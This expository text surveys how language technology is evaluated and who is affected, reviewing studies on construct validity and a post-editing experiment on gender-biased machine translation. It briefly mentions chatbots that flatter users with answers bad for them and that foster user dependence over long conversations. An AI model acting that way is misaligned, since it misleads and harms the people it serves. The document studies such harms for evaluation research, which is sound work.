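The two lists show who can be harmed, but not what a particular study has measured. To work that out, it helps to ask who set the criteria, who bears the consequences, and whether the result describes the output or the person.

A score of 85 for a translation describes the output, not the experience of a person who spent four minutes correcting it. Adding raters can make the score more precise, but even a thousand ratings of the translation would not show how it affected the people who used it.

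Criteria matter because a result can describe people and still leave out what they care about. Raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote. In some health studies, clinicians judged on patients' behalf how understandable an answer would be. Users have their own criteria. The woman with the biography may forgive several stiff sentences but not a single noun that refers to her as a man. A researcher who times her corrections learns something real about her, but has still chosen time as the criterion for her.

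A rater gets the same pay whether a translation is good or bad, but a user who sends it off in a job application may be turned down because of its errors.

| Role | What does the result describe? | Who sets the criteria? | Who bears the consequences of bad output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The labelled text, or a model trained on it | Researchers or their clients | Mostly other people, later on |
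| Rater | The system's output | Researchers | Other people |
| Test participant | The participant's time, decisions or experience | Usually researchers | Usually nobody, because the task is only a test |
| User | The user, if somebody measures what happens to them | The user, in real use; researchers choose what to measure | The user, and often others |
| Indirect stakeholder | The stakeholder, but only if researchers seek them out | Usually the developer or the organisation that uses the system | The stakeholder |
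| Data subject | The text, or a model trained on it | Developers | The data subject, if the system exposes or misrepresents them; otherwise other people |

The table describes typical cases. Actual studies often mix the answers.

### Hard cases

After their review, Savoldi and colleagues ran an experiment on how biased translation harms a person who needs a text about themselves in another language, such as a woman who needs her biography translated. Most of the participants were professional translators standing in for that person. They corrected machine translations while the researchers recorded their time and edits. Ordinary users differ widely in their language skills and might overlook a wrong ending, which would have made the measurements noisier.

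The translators were test participants standing in for users. They weren't evaluators, because the results describe their work and not their opinion of the output. They also weren't the users the researchers had in mind, because the sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks, the researchers told them which gender to produce, and a missed error would not have embarrassed anyone.

This is a reasonable way to measure effort. Savoldi and colleagues think it probably understates the harm, since someone who knows the language less well might have to look words up or miss the error altogether. The method can't measure how a woman feels when she finds herself described as a man. In their ordinary jobs, though, the same translators may be users in the full sense. If a client pays them a flat rate per word, the extra corrections take time they aren't paid for.

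Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to contest a parking fine, likes the confident answer, clicks the thumbs-up button, and loses the appeal a month later. By rating the answer, she does an evaluator's job. Unlike a hired rater, she has a stake in the answer and judges it by her own standards, although the company chose to give her a thumbs-up button rather than, say, a question about the outcome.

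The click records how satisfied she was with an answer at that moment. That is useful evidence, but the company can't learn from it whether the answer helped her, or that she lost. A total of such clicks is therefore closer to a model-centric result than it looks, even though every click comes from a real user. This matters more when developers also use the clicks to train the model.

**A member of a targeted group who labels hate speech** has a stake in any moderation system trained on the labels. If the system lets abuse through, she will be among the people who have to read it. She can also suffer if it removes too much. Bender cites work by Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that outsiders were more likely to label a group's way of writing as offensive. A system trained on those labels may flag harmless posts for their dialect alone.

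Her experience probably makes her a better annotator for this task, but it doesn't by itself turn the project into a study of affected people. If the researchers take the majority label for each post, outsiders can outvote her, and the result describes only the posts. If they compare her group's labels with those of outsiders, they learn something about how the group reads such language. To find out whether the system protects her, they would have to look at what she encounters online after a platform starts using it.

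When a doctor uses an AI note-taker, the doctor is the user and the patient is an indirect stakeholder, who may receive the wrong treatment if the notes leave out an allergy. The patient is also a data subject, because the notes consist largely of what she said. If she later reads them, she interacts with the system's output, which makes her a direct stakeholder by Friedman's definition.

Researchers could run at least three studies of the note-taker. They could ask clinicians to rate the notes for accuracy, which would measure the quality of the output. They could time how long doctors spend on paperwork, which would measure the effect on users. They could also follow the patients and count how often an error in the notes led to a wrong prescription. A hospital could have excellent results from the first two studies and still know very little about how the notes affect patients.

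The positions can also be reversed. *Electronic Health Records Are More Than a Work Tool* (2019) examines a Swedish service that lets patients read their own records. Here patients were the direct stakeholders and physicians the indirect ones. Health professionals heavily criticised the service when it was introduced, while patients welcomed it, so asking either group to speak for the other would have given the wrong answer.

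Researchers might use an LLM to play a user, for example by instructing it to act as a patient with a headache and consult a medical chatbot. The transcript may look like one from a user study. But no one has a headache, the researchers wrote the patient's goals, and the chatbot's advice doesn't affect anyone's health. The result describes how two models interact.

A simulated user is an instrument, much like the user models that Heuer and Buschek proposed for quick design checks. It may be useful if its results predict those of real people, but researchers can only confirm this by testing real people.

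### The study design decides which role counts

One person can hold several of these roles at once. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an urban planner who uses a simulation to assess transport plans for the area where the planner lives. The planner is both a direct stakeholder, as a user of the simulation, and an indirect one, as a resident. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, many of whom fitted more than one description. People also move between roles. One interviewee had become an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker.

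Readers need to know how a study was designed as well as who took part. If 50 patients took part, they may have rated answers, carried out a timed task or reported on their own treatment.

Similarly, the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research in the US, defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that crowdworkers meet this definition only if the researcher's analysis is about them, not if the data merely comes from them. When workers mark parts of speech to train a model, the researchers learn about language, not about the workers.

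They support this with an argument from symmetry. Researchers sometimes do the labelling themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own experiment. A crowdworker who does the same task should have the same status, as an extra member of the research team.

Whether someone doing a task is a subject can depend on what the researchers ask. In a study by Khashabi and colleagues, some crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage while others edited suggested questions. Both groups were doing ordinary data production, but the researchers wanted to know which method gave better results, so their analysis was about the workers.

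A person's role can change even after their work is finished. Geva and colleagues took anonymised datasets that other teams had released and trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. People who had been paid to write questions thus became the object of study. Kaushik and colleagues see a loophole here, because either team might not need an ethics review. The team that collects the data doesn't study the workers, and the team that studies them later never interacts with them.

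Shmueli and colleagues are less confident that anyone can separate information "about" workers from information "from" them. A worker's hate-speech labels may reveal their politics, and their emotion labels may reveal their mood. The most popular crowdwork platform also gives researchers the time each task took, even if they didn't ask for it. This is a good reason to protect workers even when nobody plans to study them, as the reuse of those datasets shows. For interpreting results, however, the test that Kaushik and colleagues propose is more useful, because a paper's findings are about workers only if somebody analyses the labels for what they reveal about the workers.

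The legal test for research on human subjects only covers what the result describes, so a study can meet every requirement without including anyone the system will affect. The translators who corrected biographies, for example, were the subject of the analysis, but the biographies were not about them.

### People who never touch the system

"Evaluator != User" is arguably too narrow, since language technology harms some people who never use it. The woman with the biography is a user only if she translates it herself. If a conference organiser does it for her, she is an indirect stakeholder and may first see the mistake in the printed programme. The person police arrested over a mistranslation hadn't asked for a translation either.

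Sometimes the user's interests conflict with those of the affected person. Bender mentions a program that rejects an applicant because it has learned that typically "masculine" hobbies are associated with being hired. The user of that program is the employer. A study might find that recruiters like the software and save an hour a day. That would reasonably count as a human-centred result, even though it wouldn't show how the software affects the rejected applicant.

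NLP researchers who think carefully about users can still overlook people affected by a system they don't use. *Translational NLP* (Newman-Griffis, Lehman and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework for turning basic research into working applications, with medicine as the main example. Its three kinds of stakeholder are NLP experts, subject matter experts such as doctors, and end users. It mentions patients as a source of language to collect, but has no category for a patient whose care depends on somebody else's use of the system.

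Other writers don't identify the affected people at all. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) checks papers against Bender's typology and finds that they often leave unclear how a biased system would harm anyone.

Designers outside NLP noticed the problem earlier. The international standard for human-centred design deliberately avoids the term "user-centred". Its stated reason, according to NHS Digital's *How a 20 year old standard is still relevant today*, is that design affects more people than "those typically considered as users". The current edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), passed its latest review in 2025.

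European legislators faced the same ambiguity in the EU's AI Act. Yesiltuna (2026) describes how members of the European Parliament proposed replacing "user" with "deployer" and adding terms such as "end recipient", "AI subject" and "affected person". The Act describes a deployer as any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 13*). An affected person has a separate right to demand an explanation from the deployer if it used certain high-risk systems to reach a decision that significantly affects that person's health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). In the hiring example, the employer is the deployer and the applicant can ask for the explanation.

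The objection is therefore correct, and "affected person" is the better general term. However, it is hard to say where the group ends. Bender's later list includes the environmental damage from training ever larger models, which affects everyone to some degree, and no researcher can study everyone. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is now a stakeholder, and note the criticism that such a broad category can distract from marginalised groups.

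Friedman and colleagues foresaw this and suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom a system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula, but would also consider who lacks a voice in the design. Neither suggestion gives a way to weigh one person's arrest against a small annoyance for millions, but they are enough to put the rejected applicant ahead of, for example, the shareholders of the company that sold the software.

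An older experiment outside NLP shows that researchers can study indirect stakeholders without enormous effort. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave people in offices a large screen with a live view of a public plaza, to test whether it would benefit them as much as a window. The people walking through the plaza had not agreed to be shown, so the team surveyed 750 of them, interviewed another 30 in depth, and asked the office workers some of the same questions. Women in the two groups answered alike, but men in the plaza were more likely than men who had watched the screen to object to the display of people's images. The team could not have found this difference by questioning only the users.

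## The argument that evaluation without affected people misses harm

When Savoldi and colleagues complain that evaluators are not users, they rely on a more general argument, which applies to any language technology:

1. Whether an output harms someone depends on the person and the situation as well as on the output.
2. Model-centric evaluation records only the output.
3. Its scores do not reliably predict what happens to people.
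4. Evaluators' judgements do not fill the gap, because evaluators do not bear the consequences.

Therefore a system can do well in such an evaluation and still harm people.

Researchers developed the parts of this argument in separate papers between 2019 and 2023. Premises 1 and 2 do not establish the conclusion by themselves. A thermometer records only a patient's temperature, but a doctor can infer much more from it, and a translation score might be informative in the same way. Premises 3 and 4 rule out this possibility, so the argument depends mostly on them.

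### The same output can help one person and harm another

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on "bias" in NLP systems to find out what their authors thought was wrong with the behaviour they measured. Nearly a third gave no apparent ethical reason for concern, and these often treated bias as something that lowers a system's performance. Thirty mentioned allocative harms, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some researchers measured stereotypes inside a model and suggested that these might distort a program that sorts job applications, but did not check whether they did.

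Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to say which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The answers can change what researchers need to measure. For example, if a moderation system flags harmless tweets because they are in African American English, a researcher could report a difference in error rates between two kinds of text. But error rates don't measure whether the people who write the tweets lose posts to wrongful removal or change how they write to avoid it.

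Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), who work at Microsoft, worked with disabled people to develop a test of how chatbots harm them. Their paper, *DisaBench*, describes a case in which the harm depends almost entirely on the reader. In one prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A parent planning a school trip might find such a list useful, but it feeds the anxiety of someone with agoraphobia.

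Many researchers still leave Blodgett's questions unanswered. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* applies them to 20 papers from 2025 and finds that some define bias only as worse performance on non-Western material. Others are more specific, including one showing that LLMs gave Indian job seekers lower interview scores than British ones because of their speaking style. The 20 papers are not a random sample, so the review shows that the problem persists but not how common it is.

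*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adds that harm can depend on the course of a conversation. Over many exchanges, a chatbot might encourage a user to depend on it, even though each response looks harmless. A benchmark that scores responses one at a time would miss this.

### What a leaderboard leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue for premise 2 using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on a shared test, as if it were a consumer that cares only about rank. They compare it with NLP practitioners, who also care about a model's size, speed and energy use.

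Suppose the best model gets 92% of a test right. A small, fast model that gets 85% right might be ideal for a phone, but it wouldn't top the leaderboard, so the ranking gives developers little reason to build it. Working equally well for all groups of people doesn't raise a model's rank either.

The "users" in this paper are practitioners who choose models, not patients or job applicants. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest publishing each model's size, speed and energy use so that practitioners can make their own rankings. This works for properties of the model, but a wrong dose of medicine isn't one, so reporting it would require studying patients.

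Evaluations can even leave out part of a model's output. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) points out that researchers commonly evaluate only a model's predictions and ignore other outputs, such as confidence scores. A reader who can't check a translation might be safer with a system that warns them when it is unsure, but a score based only on the translation would not reflect that benefit.

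Premise 2 is nearly true by the definition of "model-centric", but it is an open question how much of the field's evaluation is model-centric. Nearly all of it was in the research on gender bias in translation that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed.

### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) provides the concepts needed to test premise 3. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as intelligence, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, so they have to measure something observable in its place. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful those measurements are as measurements of the construct.

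Their clearest example comes from American healthcare, where some programmes use software to help choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra support. The software's developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but had it predict the cost of their care instead.

Suppose Ann and Ben have equally severe diabetes. Ann sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Ben lives far from a clinic and can't take time off work, so his care costs $5,000. A program that ranks patients' need by their predicted costs will rate Ann as much needier than Ben, even if it predicts next year's costs perfectly. A test of its cost predictions would not detect this mistake.

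Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem in a real program. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same predicted costs. Jacobs and Wallach use the case to illustrate several aspects of construct validity:

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Mostly, since sicker people tend to cost more |
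| Content validity | Does the measure capture the construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also reflects access to care |
| Discriminant validity | Does the measure avoid tracking things it shouldn't? | No, it tracks race in a way that need does not explain |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Poorly, because equal predicted costs did not mean equal health |
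| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients miss out on help |

They also list convergent validity (whether the measurements agree with other measures already known to be good) and hypothesis validity (whether they support interesting hypotheses about the construct).

In language technology, the construct might be how well a translated discharge letter serves a patient, and the measure might be a score for the text. According to Premise 3, such scores have low predictive validity. Good results on new test sentences don't refute this, just as accurate cost predictions for new patients would not have helped Ben.

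Researchers have recently applied the same concepts to LLMs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on LLM benchmarks and warns about weak links between test questions and the abilities they are supposed to measure. Predicting what happens to people also requires a link between those abilities and people's outcomes. A benchmark might measure medical knowledge very well, but a knowledgeable chatbot can still leave a patient confused about what to do.

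Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, restate the argument most fully. They want to evaluate a system by its utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measures, such as the quality of a person's decisions and how much they can do without help. The result depends on what counts as "before". If researchers compare a student who uses a chatbot with the same student working alone today, they learn how much the chatbot helps with homework. If they compare the student's unaided work now with unaided work before the chatbot arrived, they learn whether the student learned anything from it. The chatbot can improve the student's homework while making their unaided work worse.

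Mondal and Bhardwaj support their position with 28 deployments in which, they argue, benchmark results did not reflect usefulness. One is a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, which missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients, although it had done well in internal tests. Because the examples are all failures, they show that good scores and bad results can occur together, but not how often they do. The sepsis program also isn't a language system, so it supports the general point about measurement more than the specific one about NLP.

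### What raters don't know

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, explain why human ratings may not help. The socio-technical gap, Mark Ackerman's term, is the difference between what people need from a technology in a particular setting and what it can do. Liao and Xiao want evaluations to show how large the gap is, which requires them to be realistic about both the setting and people's requirements.

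One example is an LLM that summarises old emails and chats so that a user can write the next message. The user needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps with the reply. A rater can judge whether the summary is fluent and agrees with the original messages, but can't easily judge whether it helps with the reply without knowing when and why the user will read it.

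Liao and Xiao object that raters lack context, whereas premise 4 is about their lack of a stake. Researchers can supply context by telling raters how somebody will use the system, as Liao and Xiao suggest, but they cannot give raters the stake of the person who has to send the email.

People with no stake can still judge well. An insurance assessor, for example, can estimate the flood damage to a house without living in it. But people with something to lose may read more carefully, and they eventually learn the outcome. The user with the parking fine found out that she had lost, which a hired rater never would.

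But she rated the advice before she knew the result, so her rating may have been no better than the rater's. Studies of flattering chatbots suggest that users can prefer answers that are bad for them. Premise 4 therefore supports measuring what happens to users more than it supports asking them for ratings.

### Harms that anyone can see in the output

Some harms can be identified without studying the people affected. A chatbot that calls a user a racial slur has done something wrong whether or not the user reports it, and one that prints a private person's home address has already exposed that person. Blodgett and colleagues accept part of this, since they regard demeaning and stereotyped language as harmful in itself, even if nobody loses a job because of it.

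Premise 1 is therefore true of many harms but not all. Model-centric evaluation is the better method for slurs and leaked addresses, because a program can check a million outputs before the public sees any of them, while waiting for people to be harmed would be slow and cruel.

Somebody still has to decide what the program should look for. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators often skip this step and go straight from a vague idea to a test. For example, to measure how often a model repeats its training data, which may be private, evaluators have to decide whether repeating 30 consecutive word fragments is enough to count, or 50, and whether a translated copy counts.

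Demeaning language is harder to define. A team might count phrases that compare a group to animals or a disease. Disabled people might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", which outsiders often intend as praise. A filter based on the list could also harm members of the group by blocking text they had asked for, such as help with writing about their own experiences. Evaluators can therefore identify these harms from the output, but they may need affected people to help them decide what to count.

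### Cheap scores that rank systems correctly

A developer choosing between two systems needs to know which is better, and inaccurate scores can still rank them correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives good evidence for this from ImageNet, a benchmark for image-recognition software. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, the models did 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. The order also held on several other collections of images. *SHELF* (2026) reports a similar result for text, with 24 models ranking similarly on an artificial test of sorting texts by subject and on two collections of real texts.

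This is a serious challenge to premise 3, but these studies only show that one test set can predict the ranking on another. They don't compare the ranking with what happens to people. Freiesleben and Zezulka themselves say that before anyone bases a decision on a score, the score must also reflect how useful the decision is, and the decision must be fair to different groups and not harm the wider system.

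Even the top-ranked system may not be good enough to use. If five medical chatbots all give dangerous advice, one of them still comes first. A ranking can also mislead a buyer about how much better the winner is. In *ChatBench* (2025), one model's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than another's when the models were tested alone, but the gap shrank to five points in one of the conditions where people used them. A company might reasonably choose the weaker model if it was cheaper or could run on a phone.

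That result also counts against part of Mondal and Bhardwaj's claim that good benchmark performance is "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of usefulness wherever the consequences are more than trivial. If people do nearly as well with a much lower-scoring model, a high score isn't always necessary.

Premise 3 is reduced to a demand that developers check their proxies. Liao and Xiao accept methods that need few resources for early work on a new algorithm, but call it irresponsible to make a system widely available after using only these. They want researchers to validate such measures against studies of real use. Mondal and Bhardwaj compare this to medicine, where researchers validate a biological marker before relying on it in place of a patient's actual health. A proxy can replace many studies of affected people, but somebody has to do at least one to show that the proxy works.

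### Harms that affected people can't see

Ben would probably never have found out that the software had passed him over. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the pattern because they had data on many patients. A job applicant usually can't compare their score with other people's either. Kim and colleagues note that the list of outdoor dangers looks like a correct answer, so an anxious user may have no reason to report it.

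Other harms appear only when researchers compare groups. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, criticise human-centred evaluation for focusing on individual users. They ask which students are best equipped to use ChatGPT for their assignments, and which are more likely to be caught for plagiarism. Every student surveyed might be satisfied with ChatGPT even if the gap between richer and poorer students grew.

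Premise 4 would therefore be false if it meant that only affected people can recognise harm. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the software's predictions with the patients' health, not by rating its output. Their success supports letting experts study what happens to people, but it gives little support for letting them judge from the output alone.

### Affected people disagree

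Kim and colleagues ran 175 prompts on three models and had four evaluators with disabilities label the 525 responses as harmful or safe. Two evaluators labelled each response, and the two disagreed on 27% of the responses. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.31. For responses that might express pity or glorify disabled people, it was 0.09.

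The disagreement supports premise 1, because harm that depends on the person should look different to different people. But it is also a problem for the remedy that many supporters of the argument propose, which is to ask affected people whether a response is harmful. Affected people may give different answers, and researchers then have to decide whose answer to use.

In this study, a fifth person with experience of testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour settled the disputes between evaluators. The three models ranked in the same order with or without the disputed responses, which supports the view that rankings are robust. But the harm rates changed. Grok-3's rate was 17% when the researchers counted only the responses on which both evaluators agreed, and 23% after the fifth person ruled on the rest. A company with a 20% limit would have released the model based on the first figure but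 not the second.

Deciding who counts as affected is also hard. The evaluators had experience of limited mobility, low vision, neurodiversity and mental illness, but the test also included prompts about deafness. A person with low vision may be no better than anyone else at judging advice for a deaf user. More than 100 disabled people had taken part in the workshops that shaped the harm categories, so the categories drew on wider experience than the evaluators' labels did.

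### What would refute premises 3 and 4

Both premises are empirical, and researchers could refute them for a particular kind of system.

Someone trying to refute premise 3 could record the benchmark scores of several medical chatbots, assign the chatbots at random to people with real health questions, and observe what the people do. The premise would be false for this use if the scores predicted which chatbots led to worse decisions, how much worse, and for whom. The predictions would also have to hold for new chatbots, since it is easy to find a formula that fits old results.

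*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a cheaper study that compares the benchmark scores of four chat models with people's choices between pairs of responses. Even a perfect match would not refute premise 3, because it would show only that the scores predict those choices, not that they predict what happens to people.

To refute premise 4, researchers could show evaluators the responses from the medical trial, without the results, and ask which ones led to a bad decision. If the evaluators identified nearly all of the harmful responses without wrongly flagging many others, their lack of a stake wouldn't matter. Matching the users' own ratings would not be enough, because both groups might like the same bad advice.

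The argument's conclusion is only that an evaluation *can* pass a harmful system, which is harder to refute than these premises because one example is enough to prove it. But a team deciding whether to pay for a study with users needs to know how often evaluations miss harm in systems like theirs. Researchers have begun to make the comparisons needed to estimate this for translation and medical advice.

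## Bias scores compared with what biased translation costs users

Savoldi and colleagues made one of these comparisons for gender bias in translation. Their review had shown that hardly anyone studied the people affected, so they measured how much more work it takes to correct a machine translation about a woman than one about a man. They then checked whether automatic bias scores predicted the difference.

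### Correcting each text twice

Participants did post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. The researchers used Google Translate to translate English sentences into Italian, Spanish or German. One participant then corrected a sentence so that the people in it were women, and another so that they were men. Apart from gender, they were supposed to fix only essential errors.

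There were three kinds of sentences. Some came from Wikipedia biographies and gave no clue to the person's gender, such as one about a Hatoyama who worked as an assistant professor. Others were first-person sentences from TED talks. The third kind, also from Wikipedia, did contain a clue, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", which the dataset pairs with a "he" version. In both versions, the pronoun gave Google Translate the information it needed to get the gender right.

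The researchers drew five samples of 250 sentences, three for Italian and one each for Spanish and German. The sentences were corrected by 88 people in six groups of 14 or 16. Five groups were professional translators, one for each sample. The sixth was 14 Italian high-school students with good English, who worked on the Italian sample without gender clues, as one of the professional groups did. Each person corrected about 15 sentences into the feminine and 15 others into the masculine, so a slow or fussy editor added time to both sides of the comparison. The researchers varied which came first. The participants didn't know the purpose of the study, and none of them saw the same sentence twice.

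The researchers recorded editing time and calculated an edit rate called HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate). An edit is a word that the editor inserts, deletes or replaces, or a run of words that they move:

HTER = 100 × number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected translation

One English sentence in the data is "The doctor and some of the patients had signed off to purchase it." Suppose the machine produces the masculine Spanish version, *El doctor y algunos de los pacientes se habían apuntado para comprarlo*. An editor who needs the masculine changes nothing, so the HTER is 0, but one who needs the feminine has to change *El doctor* to *La doctora*, *algunos* to *algunas* and *los* to *las*. Those four edits in 12 words give an HTER of 33.3.

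### The extra work

| Sample (250 sentences) | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, TED talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, no clue | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, no clue | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 | 242 / 93 |
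| German, no clue | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, no clue, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 | 221 / 64 |

The table gives times in hours and minutes for the whole sample. On average, the feminine version of a sentence took 35 seconds to edit and the masculine version 16. The average edit rate was about three times as high for the feminine version. The paper's summary puts it at four times, which the table doesn't support. When the English text used "she", the gap in editing time was smaller, but the feminine version still took 36% longer.

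Savoldi and colleagues report that the gap widened "significantly" among students. For the Italian sentences with no clue to gender, students took 330% longer on the feminine version than on the masculine, compared with 178% for professionals. But the extra time was nearly the same, at 1 hour 38 minutes for students and 1 hour 41 minutes for professionals. The percentages differ because students corrected little besides gender, so their masculine versions took less time. The students' results are useful because they isolate the work that gender bias causes, but they don't show that inexperienced people suffer more from it.

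The researchers counted zero seconds for any sentence that needed no change, although an editor still has to read it. Most of the unchanged sentences were masculine, so leaving out this reading time inflates the gap. If reading a sentence and its translation takes ten seconds, the omission would account for about 26 of the 79 minutes in the average gap. The edit rates don't have this problem, and they show a larger relative difference than the times do, so the finding that women's texts need more work is secure.

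### Who pays for the corrections

Many people hire a translator to correct a text instead of doing it themselves. Savoldi and colleagues worked out what this would cost for 5,629 words, the average length of the three Italian samples that professionals edited. They assumed a full translation rate of €0.09 per word and two common ways of charging for post-editing.

Under the first pricing scheme, the translator charges 35% of the full rate if the edit rate (HTER) is 10 or less, and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. The masculine versions averaged 4.60, so they cost €0.0315 a word, or €177.30 in total. The feminine versions averaged 10.92, so they cost €0.036 a word, or €202.63 in total. A woman would pay 14% more than a man for the same text.

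The 14% depends heavily on where the price bands fall. If the feminine average had been one point lower, both customers would have paid the same. In two of the three Italian samples, the feminine and masculine rates are in the same band, and only the Wikipedia sentences without a clue would have cost a woman more.

Under the second arrangement, the client pays a flat rate per word, so both versions cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra editing for no extra pay. In these three samples, the recorded editing took an average of 2 hours 43 minutes for the feminine version and 1 hour 32 minutes for the masculine. Savoldi and colleagues point out that underpaid translators may also make fewer corrections than the text needs, which would leave the woman with a worse translation.

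### Did the automatic scores predict the work?

Each English sentence in these datasets comes with two human translations that differ only in gender. Researchers calculate a bias score by using BLEU to compare the machine's output with each translation, then subtracting one BLEU score from the other. In the example above, the masculine output matches every word of the masculine translation but only eight of the 12 words in the feminine one, so its BLEU score is lower against the feminine translation.

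Savoldi and colleagues calculated this gap for every sentence and compared it with the gaps in edits and time. The correlations were −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time per word. They are negative because better translations have higher BLEU scores and need less editing. Squaring −0.19 gives 0.036, so the BLEU gap accounts for less than 4% of the variation in extra edits. The correlations were weaker for COMET, the newer metric trained on human scores, at −0.12 and −0.17.

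Part of the reason is that BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. A wrong word in the middle of a sentence breaks four of the four-word runs, while a wrong word at the end breaks only one, although the editor replaces one word in either case.

But some of the mismatch is noise in the human measurements. Different people corrected the two versions of a sentence, so the gap for any one sentence partly reflects differences in how they edit. The gap in edits and the gap in time had a correlation of only 0.54, even though both came from the same editing sessions. No automatic score could have predicted such noisy figures very well.

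A weak correlation between sentences also doesn't mean that BLEU is useless for whole test sets, which are what its designers had in mind. The relative BLEU gaps put the five samples in exactly the same order as the relative gaps in the professionals' time and edits:

| Sample | BLEU lower for feminine by | Feminine took longer by |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in English | 5% | 36% |
| Italian, TED talks | 15% | 76% |
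| Spanish, no clue | 20% | 81% |
| Italian, no clue | 23% | 178% |
| German, no clue | 25% | 334% |

There are only five samples, and the match is worse for absolute gaps. Spanish has the largest gap in BLEU points but the second-smallest gap in minutes. Still, the sentence-level result doesn't show that the automatic scores were unrelated to people's work.

Savoldi and colleagues also object that the automatic gaps look much smaller than the human ones. This objection is weaker, since a percentage of a BLEU score and a percentage of an hour are not comparable, and most of the words BLEU counts have nothing to do with gender. Still, nobody could work out from the 25% for German that a woman's text would take an extra hour and 42 minutes.

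Savoldi and colleagues tested only Google Translate, so they can't say whether a bias score would correctly rank it against a competitor, which a developer or buyer would want to know. They also didn't test a score based only on the gendered words. The TED dataset comes with a program that checks those words, but the team used it to select sentences, not to predict effort. Such a score might predict effort considerably better than BLEU does.

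### From translators to ordinary users

Every sentence in the study contained at least one word that depends on gender. That is realistic for a biography or a CV, but in a text where only one sentence in ten refers to a person, the extra work per page would be much smaller. Savoldi and colleagues also covered only feminine and masculine forms. They left out non-binary forms because these are not yet standardised, and the time people spent choosing a form would have been hard to separate from the time spent correcting the machine's translation.

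The larger limitation is that the translators and students stood in for the women concerned. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite an estimate that 99.97% of people who use online machine translation are not professional translators. They also cite a survey of 2,520 people who work in British public services. A third had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care, but also in policing, the courts and emergency services. Few had any training, and many used Google Translate or ChatGPT on their own phones.

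Most of these people couldn't have done the post-editing task, because they don't know the other language well enough. They send a biased translation with the mistakes still in it, rather than spending an hour correcting it.

Carpuat and her 19 co-authors, who come from NLP, HCI, translation studies and medicine, want developers to design for lay users. Professional translators get a brief that explains who will read the text and why, but lay users get only a text box, even though getting the gist of a news story, publishing an announcement and holding a conversation require different levels of accuracy. They also want tools that help people judge the risk of relying on a translation, and research on how translation affects everyone involved, including those who only receive the translated text.

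Their paper is a review and research agenda with no new experiment, but some of the studies it covers suggest that users are poor at spotting the errors that matter. Clumsy wording reduces people's trust more than a wrong meaning does, even though a wrong meaning is more likely to mislead them. A Spanish sentence that refers to a woman as *el doctor* reads smoothly, so readers have little reason to doubt it.

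A popular way to check a translation is to translate it back into English and see whether it still makes sense. In a 2021 experiment, Zouhar and colleagues found that showing people a back-translation made them more confident but didn't improve the texts they produced. Back-translation would be particularly unhelpful for detecting gender bias, because *el doctor* and *la doctora* both become "the doctor" in English.

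### Standard bias tests and realistic texts

Many people now use LLMs to write texts as well as translate them. Developers often test these models for bias with short, artificial prompts. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether one such test predicts bias in longer texts like those users might request.

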